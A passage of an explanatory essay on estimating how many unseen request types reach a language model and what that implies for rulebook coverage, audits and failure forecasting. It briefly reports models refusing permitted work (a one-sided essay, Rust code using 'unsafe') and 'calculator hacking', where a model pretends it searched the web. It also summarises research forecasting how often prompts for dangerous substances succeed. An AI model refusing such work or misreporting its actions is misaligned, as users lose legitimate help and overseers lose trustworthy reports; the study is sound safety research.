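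### Telling drift from rare types surfacing

Some new types were always possible but hadn't yet come up, while others appear because of drift, or changes over time in what people ask for. For example, nobody asks for help with a tax form before the government introduces it. An estimate based on last year's counts can't account for requests about a form introduced this year, so a forecast needs a separate check for drift.

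To check for drift, the analyst can compare the accumulation curve in time order with the shuffled curves. Without drift, the time-ordered curve should fall among the shuffled ones, because the real order is then just another random ordering. In the example log, about 95% of shuffles would have between 1,610 and 1,690 types in the first 5,000 requests. If the first 5,000 requests in time order had only 1,400 types, the second half would have brought 1,100 new types instead of the roughly 850 expected from shuffling, a novelty rate of 22% instead of 17%.

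Repetition by individual users can produce the same gap. If someone asks about medieval drainage five times in one week, all five requests fall in the same half, but shuffling would usually spread them over both. Keeping only each user's first request of each type before drawing the curves removes this effect. If the gap remains, reading the late-arriving types can show whether they involve new products, laws or events.

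Two of Eriksson's datasets differ in how much the order of the data matters. In *Hamlet*, 35% of the distinct words first appear in the second half of the play, and a random half of the words leaves 34% unseen, so the order hardly matters. In a sample of private messages from a college social network, 40% of the people first appeared in the second half, compared with 31% after shuffling. With half of the messages available, the smoothed series missed the total number of people by 3.3% on average in shuffled data and by 20.4% in the real order. Testing the method only on shuffled data would therefore have greatly understated its error.

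Eriksson suggests testing a forecasting method by fitting it to the early part of the data and predicting the rest. A developer with a year of requests could use the first six months to predict the next six. In the drift example, if the rare types in the first half follow the same exponent of 0.6, the Good–Toulmin series predicts about 720 new types in the second half, with an interval of ±90. The actual number was 1,100. An error that large should widen the error bars on the next forecast. A successful test supports forecasts only for a similar period ahead, and a major product launch could still make them wrong.

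#### Google's new searches

Google has published a novelty rate for years. Weinstein says in *Debbie Weinstein's remarks at OMR Germany* that the company handles over 5 trillion searches a year and that 15% of each day's searches have never been asked before, which is about 2 billion new searches a day. The rate used to be higher. Udi Manber, a Google vice president, put it at 20% to 25% in a presentation reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007).

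The figure has since held steady. Google's John Mueller told an audience that it is "always around 15%" when the company recalculates it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. He had expected people to run out of new searches eventually, and then expected AI to push the rate up. He explained the steady rate by saying that life keeps changing.

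A novelty rate that stays steady as the history grows is hard to reconcile with a fixed distribution like the example log's. With a growth exponent of 0.6, a history ten times as long would cut the rate from 15% to 6%. Drift would explain the steady rate, since new names, products and news appear every day.

But an exponent close to 1 would make the decline hard to notice. With an exponent of 0.95, doubling the history lowers the rate only from 15% to 14.5%, which a speaker would still round to "around 15%". Even the drop since 2007 would fit a fixed distribution with an exponent of 0.9 if Google's history has grown about 60-fold since then. Alternatively, Google may compare each day with a limited period, such as the previous few months. The rate could then stay constant indefinitely without any drift, because the comparison sample wouldn't grow.

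The statements also don't define a new search. If any new string of characters qualifies, an old question counts as new when it contains a misspelling or a different travel date. The figure shows that people keep typing new strings, but it doesn't measure how often they bring new kinds of situation.

### When one new request leads to another

Drift can come from users as well as from outside events. Someone who learns that a model can plan a parrot's funeral may come back for a eulogy and then for advice on telling the children. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) models this with an urn of colored balls. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with ρ extra copies of the same color, which makes familiar colors more likely to recur. If the color has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in new colors.

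The novelty rate is the share of balls in the urn whose colors have not yet been drawn. After n draws that have produced D different colors, the urn holds about νD such balls out of about ρn + (ν + 1)D in total. If ρ is larger than ν, ρn eventually makes up nearly all of the total, and the chance of a new color is about (ν/ρ) × D/n. This is the slope of an accumulation curve with growth exponent ν/ρ, so ρ = 5 and ν = 3 give the example log's exponent of 0.6. If ν is larger than ρ, the novelty rate settles at (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), which is 15% when ρ = 16 and ν = 19.

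Tria and colleagues examined words in books, songs played on Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on a bookmarking site. The novelty rate fell over time in all four. Related items, such as songs by the same artist, came in clusters, and shuffling the data weakened the clusters. The clustering fits the idea that one novelty triggers another, but a new album or a news story could also cause it. The researchers acknowledge that they could observe only what people did, not the possibilities each novelty opened up.

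If triggering is common in requests to language models, some future types aren't yet possible when the analyst takes the sample. The urn's steady 15% would then look the same in a single log as the 15% from a fixed distribution, and the analyst would need the time-ordered data to tell them apart.

#### New tasks in familiar wording

The closest evidence on language models comes from *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), a study of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. The paper uses a version of the data that separates the task in each opening message from the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program", for example, "please" is wording and the rest is the task.

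Among the 2,032 most sustained users, the average number of task types a person had used grew linearly, reaching about 0.645 × i + 0.9 after i sessions, while the number of wording types grew logarithmically. A task or wording counted as a new type if its embedding was at a cosine distance of at least 0.125 from all of that person's earlier types.

| Average per user, from the fitted curves | After 5 sessions | After 20 sessions |
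| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of task | 4.1 | 13.8 |
| Types of wording | 2.2 | 3.5 |

People therefore settled on a few ways of asking within about five sessions, but nearly two-thirds of their later sessions still involved a task that was new for them. An analyst who groups requests by wording could conclude that almost no new types are left to appear, even though grouping the same requests by task would show no sign of a slowdown.

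The straight line for tasks does not show that new types reach the service at a constant rate. Zhu and colleagues compared each task only with the same person's earlier ones, so a user's first cover letter counted as new even if thousands of others had already asked for one. The fit has an R² of 0.996, but a slowly bending curve would also look straight over so few sessions. WildChat also mixes together the tasks of people who share an internet address.

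The order of the sessions also mattered. People's tasks became more similar to their recent ones as they gained experience, and shuffling the sessions almost eliminated this trend. Changes to the product may have affected behavior too. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the wording of their first GPT-4 sessions differed much more from their last GPT-3.5 sessions than those last sessions differed from one another. A developer who forecasts new types across a model release should therefore test the forecasting method on an earlier release, if the log goes back that far.

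## Deciding what the measurements say about uncovered situations

The estimates so far concern types of request, but a developer who wants to know whether a rulebook is adequate needs the share of requests that it doesn't cover. No formula converts the estimates into that share, so someone has to check real requests against the rules.

### What it means to cover a request

A rulebook covers a request if following it settles how the model should respond. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) makes this precise for a choice between two responses. There is consensus if at least one principle prefers one response and none prefers the other, conflict if two principles prefer different responses, and indifference if no principle prefers either. Conflict and indifference leave the choice to the discretion of the person or model applying the principles, so a request that produces either is uncovered.

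A test suite covers a request if passing the tests is good evidence that the model will handle that request well. A training set covers a request if a model trained on that set handles the request well. The developer can find this out only by running the model on the request.

Existing guidance can cover a request even if no one has made one like it before. For example, a model should help plan a parrot's funeral, and it doesn't need a rule about parrots to do so. Guidance can also fail to cover a common type of request, such as a request for a one-sided essay. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) reports that all the OpenAI models tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal fits the principles on factual accuracy in OpenAI's Model Spec, but it conflicts with the principles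 that no topic is off limits and that the model should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Collecting more examples of such requests in the log would not resolve this conflict.

Training can also leave gaps inside familiar types of request. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in math word problems and found that failures were concentrated on a small subset of values. In one example, a model gets a problem about teaspoons of sugar wrong when the total is 736. Any sensible grouping rule would put all versions of that problem in one type.

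### Judging a random sample

The direct way to measure coverage is to draw requests at random and have judges decide whether the rulebook settles each one. The requests don't have to be grouped, so the result can't depend on how fine the groups are. If the judges find that 30 of 1,000 independent requests are uncovered, the share in the traffic is probably between 2% and 4%. If they find none, the share is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because at a share of 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no uncovered requests only about 5% of the time. In a service that handles a billion requests, 0.3% would still be 3 million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million judged requests with none uncovered.

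An analyst who also has frequency counts can find out how much of the problem comes from new types. Suppose judges read 500 of the 1,500 singletons in the example log and 500 of the other 8,500 requests, with these invented results.

| Requests in the example log | Share of the log | Uncovered in the sample | Contribution to the uncovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singletons | 15% | 50 of 500 | 1.5% |
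| All others | 85% | 10 of 500 | 1.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.2% |

Each singleton's type appears nowhere else in the log, so the first row estimates the chance that the next request is both uncovered and of an unseen type. This is the restricted Good–Turing estimate, with uncovered requests as the region. It is valid only if the developer wrote the rulebook without looking at this log.

In this example, 90% of requests of new types are covered, and about half of the uncovered traffic belongs to types that recur. With samples this small, either new or recurring types could account for more of the uncovered traffic. A developer who used the unseen mass of 15% as a measure of uncovered traffic would have overestimated the contribution from new types tenfold and missed the contribution from recurring types.

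### When judges disagree about a rule

The error bars above don't account for mistakes by the judges, and judges often disagree about what a rule requires. Zhang and colleagues had models write scenarios that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec. Claude flagged 48% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini flagged about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several judges, was 0.42.

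In one scenario, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response lists many accurate topics and omits those two. The judge o3 found no falsehood in the response, but Claude classified the omission as a breach of factual accuracy, and both readings are defensible.

The rule for combining judges' verdicts can matter more than the sample size. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of judges rejected the responses of all five models 9.7% of the time. When one judge's objection was enough to reject a response, all five were rejected 49.4% of the time. These scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the judges assessed responses rather than coverage, so judges may agree much more on ordinary requests.

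When few requests are uncovered, wrongly flagged requests can outnumber them even if the judges' error rates are low. Suppose 1% of requests are truly uncovered, the judges catch 80% of those, and they wrongly flag 2% of covered requests. The measured uncovered share will be about 2.8%, and most of the flagged requests will be covered. A larger sample would reduce random variation but not this error. To correct the total, careful reviewers can recheck some flagged and some unflagged requests and estimate both error rates.

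Automated judges need this check most. *SpecEval* (2025) found consistent differences in strictness among model judges, and two of them slightly favored their own outputs. Results also depend on the instructions. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models had to decide which rules a program could check mechanically. Replacing the eight worked examples in the instructions with eight equally correct ones raised accuracy from 57.7% to 75.9%, just above the 74.6% that always answering "yes" would have scored.

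When careful judges apply the same rule to the same request and reach opposite conclusions, their disagreement can be evidence that the rule doesn't settle the request. But judges also misread things, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) recounts research in which annotators disagreed even when all the principles supported the same answer. It is therefore reasonable to let judges discuss their disagreements and count only those that remain. The analyst should then publish separate figures for the share of requests that every judge, most judges and at least one judge consider uncovered.

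### Five claims about the long tail

#### "Some of today's requests are uncovered"

One confirmed example from the log is enough to prove that uncovered situations occur. Models wrote Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, so the scenarios show that the Model Spec has gaps and contradictions, but not how often users run into them. Measuring that requires an audit of real requests.

#### "The next request may be of a new type"

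This is true whenever any type of request is missing from the log, so it is informative only with a number. The Good–Turing estimate provides that number if someone has checked the rule for grouping requests into types, but it doesn't support a claim about coverage.

#### "New types will keep coming at ten times the traffic"

This claim needs a forecast. In the three populations compared in the previous section, growth from 10,000 to 100,000 requests would add about 3,650 to 7,450 types, so the claim is fairly safe for the example log. The rate is much less certain because it depends on drift and on assumptions about types not in the log.

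To turn this into a claim about rules, the developer must also assume that the rules will fail to cover future types as often as they fail to cover today's singletons. Auditing the singletons again after a few months would test that assumption.

#### "The list of situations can never be completed"

A log cannot prove that the supply of request types is endless, because a large finite supply can produce almost the same logs. For example, a pool of a trillion requests drawn from an endless supply contains at most a trillion types. If 10,000 requests are then drawn at random from the pool, with replacement, the chance of drawing the same entry twice is about one in 20,000. Unless that happens, the resulting log is statistically identical to one drawn directly from the endless supply. A statistical test that rarely gives the result "endless" for a finite supply will therefore rarely give it for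 an endless one either.

A log can't put an upper limit on the number of types, because it can't rule out vast numbers of extremely rare ones. Setting a limit requires an assumption about how rare a type can be, which the log can't confirm. For example, if no type is rarer than one request in 25,000, there can be at most 25,000 types, because their probabilities add up to 1.

People can still argue for the claim on other grounds, such as the steady arrival of new laws and products. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it for failures. If a field of use keeps producing failures that escape every finite set of fixes for the earlier ones, no finite set of fixes can handle them all. They assume this endless series of failures and did not measure it. They also note that the failures left over may have an arbitrarily small total probability.

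#### "The model will behave badly where it is uncovered"

This is a claim about the model, so the developer has to run the model on uncovered requests and judge the answers. If it answers 6 of the 30 uncovered requests badly, it probably answers between 10% and 37% of all such requests badly. The claim implies that the model does worse without a rule, so the developer should test covered requests in the same way.

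A model may still respond well in a situation its guidelines don't cover. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, someone in danger asks how to build a weapon for self-defense. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some also suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judges found all the responses compliant, so the Model Spec did not distinguish the helpful answers from the unhelpful ones, yet some models gave a helpful answer anyway. Models also failed on requests that posed no dilemma. Several refused to write Rust code using "unsafe" types, although "unsafe" refers to a standard feature of that programming language.

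### Rare requests and severe harm

The unseen mass gives every request the same weight. The value of f1 would be the same whether an unseen type was a poem in an unusual meter or a question from someone whose child has swallowed a battery.

A developer can multiply the probability of each uncovered type by the harm a bad answer would cause. Suppose one uncovered type makes up 1% of requests and another makes up one request in 100,000, and the model answers both badly every time. If each bad answer to the common type causes one unit of harm, that type causes 1,000 units per 100,000 requests. The rare type causes 500 units if a bad answer does 500 units of harm, and 5,000 if it does 5,000. Which type the developer should fix first therefore depends on the harm per bad answer, which can't be measured from the log.

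The same happens with harms that haven't occurred yet. If 10,000 independent requests have led to no serious harm, the chance of serious harm is below about 0.03% per request. The expected cost per request is then below about 0.03% of the worst possible cost, which is 30 cents if the worst outcome costs $1,000 and $3,000 if it costs $10 million. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm if there is no limit to how bad one event can be.

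### Counting failures instead of topics

Harm depends on what the model does, so some researchers count types of failure instead of types of request. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next bug a user encounters while testing software has not been discovered before.

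They call the estimate an upper bound because it is, on average, at least as high as the true value, but it can easily be too low in a single sample. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. After 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%. A developer who needs a limit that holds 95% of the time has to add a margin for sampling error.

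The chance of seeing something new also depends on whether the denominator counts failures or all sessions. Every draw in the simulation is an encounter with a bug, whereas most requests to a working model succeed. Suppose 400 of 10,000 sessions fail, and 60 of those failures are of kinds seen only once. The chance that the next failure is new is 60/400, or 15%, but the chance that the next session brings a new failure is 60/10,000, or 0.6%.

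The method needs a record of every encounter. Public bug lists usually have one entry per bug, so they are as unsuitable as a deduplicated request log. Repairs can also invalidate the estimate. An agent that always crashes while logging in never reaches the step where it would delete the wrong file. Fixing the login lets it reach that step for every user.

#### Testing until new failures are rare

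Developers tend to check their results repeatedly and stop when the numbers look good, which makes an ordinary 95% limit unreliable. Li and colleagues' limit remains valid however often developers check.

The method resembles a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new failure is below 10%. In the simplest version, each session without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance were 10% or more, the bets would be fair or unfavorable, and the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A developer who sees the total reach $20 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 10%. If there are no new failures, the total reaches $20 after 32 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that early failures reduce the total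 less.

Li and colleagues also let the developer count a failure as new only if no existing fix would prevent it. With that definition, the method measures uncovered failures directly.

They tested a simpler definition on coding sessions from SWE-chat, using a language model to identify failures and a clustering step to sort them into 538 types. About 15% of sessions contained a failure, and before testing begins all of these failures count as new. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to guarantee that at most 10% of sessions would contain a failure of an unseen type, partly because the failures were grouped so finely. With about 740 failures spread over 538 types, most types occurred only once.

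#### Rerunning real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI audits a model before release. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and searches the replies for misbehavior. After release, it repeats the measurement on real traffic.

The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new type of misbehavior would occur in 0.003% of replies or more. The post-release audit of about 700,000 replies found no new types. The conclusion that none reaches that rate assumes that the audit would detect any type with at least ten examples and that at most ten new types exist. If there were 1,000 new types, the limit for each would rise only to about 0.004%, but together they could account for almost 4% of replies. The audit therefore limits the rate of any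 single new misbehavior much more tightly than the combined rate of many rare ones.

Forecasts for known misbehaviors were usually within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The one large miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, an error they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

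#### Forecasting failures that testing did not find

A test with no failures can still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each test prompt elicits a harmful output, even when the model usually refuses. It then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

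Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and Jones and colleagues assume that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

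They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but large misses brought the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. In other tests, they used 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 500,000.

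Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. The results support extrapolating to more traffic of the same kind, but not to different traffic.

#### Discovery curves for failures

An accumulation curve for failures would show whether new types are running out. In May 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues noted that nobody had published one for any taxonomy of language-model errors. They assumed that the number of known types grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the growth rate they used for planning, finding five more types requires examining about 15 times as many failures.

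The more recent *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a curve. The paper sorts 3,211 failed runs from groups of cooperating models into 26 detailed categories.

| Failed runs sampled | Share of the 26 categories found |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Going from 50 runs to 500 added about four categories, while going from 200 to 2,000 added about two, so growth was slowing even on a logarithmic scale. But the curve had to flatten, because the researchers sampled from a fixed list of 26 categories. It shows how many runs it takes to find those known categories again, so it can't show whether others exist.

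The way researchers build these lists can also hide rare failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) added a new type from software projects only if several records showed the same mechanism, which excludes mechanisms found in only one record. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers only incidents with a completed investigation, so it omits failures that nobody has noticed. A short list of failure types is useful for deciding what to fix, but it is weak evidence that few other types exist.

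### People who search for gaps

All these estimates assume that future use will resemble past use. People who want a model to misbehave look for requests that its developer did not anticipate, and they can repeat and share any that work. A type of request that nobody sent last month may appear thousands of times this month. The unseen mass might even fall as this happens, because attackers are repeating what works instead of trying new requests.

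A prompt that elicits a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will probably look safe to a tester who tries it ten times, but someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably.

For deliberate misuse, a developer needs to know how much effort and skill it takes to find a gap, and measuring that requires testers who actively look for one. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss others by looking for the wrong kind of attack. Their own forecasts assume attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. A developer should therefore report the results of adversarial testing separately from the audit of ordinary traffic, since neither can replace the other.

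### What a long tail implies for rules and values

Anthropic argues for broad principles on the grounds that some requests will fall outside any rulebook, the model must respond to them anyway, and only something more general than the rules can guide it. An audit can establish that such requests exist and how common they are, but not whether broad values produce good answers to them, which depends on how the model was trained.

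Broad values also leave gaps. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, adding principles reduces indifference but is likely to create more conflict, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but can increase indifference. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 models on more than 300,000 scenarios that set two values against each other, and the models' behavior diverged substantially in over 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's favored efficiency. The scenarios were designed to cause conflict, so these numbers don't measure how often models diverge in ordinary traffic, but they show that several values can apply to a request without determining the response.

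Defenders of rules can reply that a model needs fewer rules than there are types of request, because one general rule can cover thousands of types. An analyst can test this by recording which rule settled each request in an audit and plotting the number of distinct rules used as requests accumulate. If 1,000 requests rely on 40 rules, and the last 500 requests added only one of them, a fairly short rulebook may be enough even though new types keep arriving. Defenders of values can answer that a rule as general as "help with harmless personal tasks" requires judgment about what is harmless, so the model still needs good values to apply it.

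Another reply is that developers can patch gaps as they appear. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that no finite list of fixes can cover every use, but argue that within a narrow product, such as a tool for reviewing contracts, failures repeat so often that a few dozen fixes could handle most of them. One study they cite found that two error types accounted for 86% of failures on a coding benchmark. But one of those types, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer, which can happen for many unrelated reasons.

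Patching works best when the same type of request returns. The average singleton in the example log has a probability of about 0.004%, so it would come up about 40 times in the next million requests, and a patch would help with nearly all of them. It can't help with the first request, which arrives before the patch exists. If a tenth of new types are uncovered, growth from 10,000 to 100,000 requests would bring roughly 365 to 745 first requests of uncovered types, depending on the population. That may be acceptable if a bad answer only requires an apology, but not if it could kill someone. Identifying a failure also doesn't guarantee a fix. For example, calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was still present in GPT-5.4.

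The two sides therefore disagree partly about how models behave, and counting request types can't resolve that part. A developer could test this by giving the same uncovered requests to two versions of a model, one trained mainly on specific rules and the other on broad principles, and having judges rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Detecting a drop in bad answers from 20% to 10% would take about 200 uncovered requests. If 3% of traffic is uncovered, the developer would have to audit about 6,700 requests to find that many.
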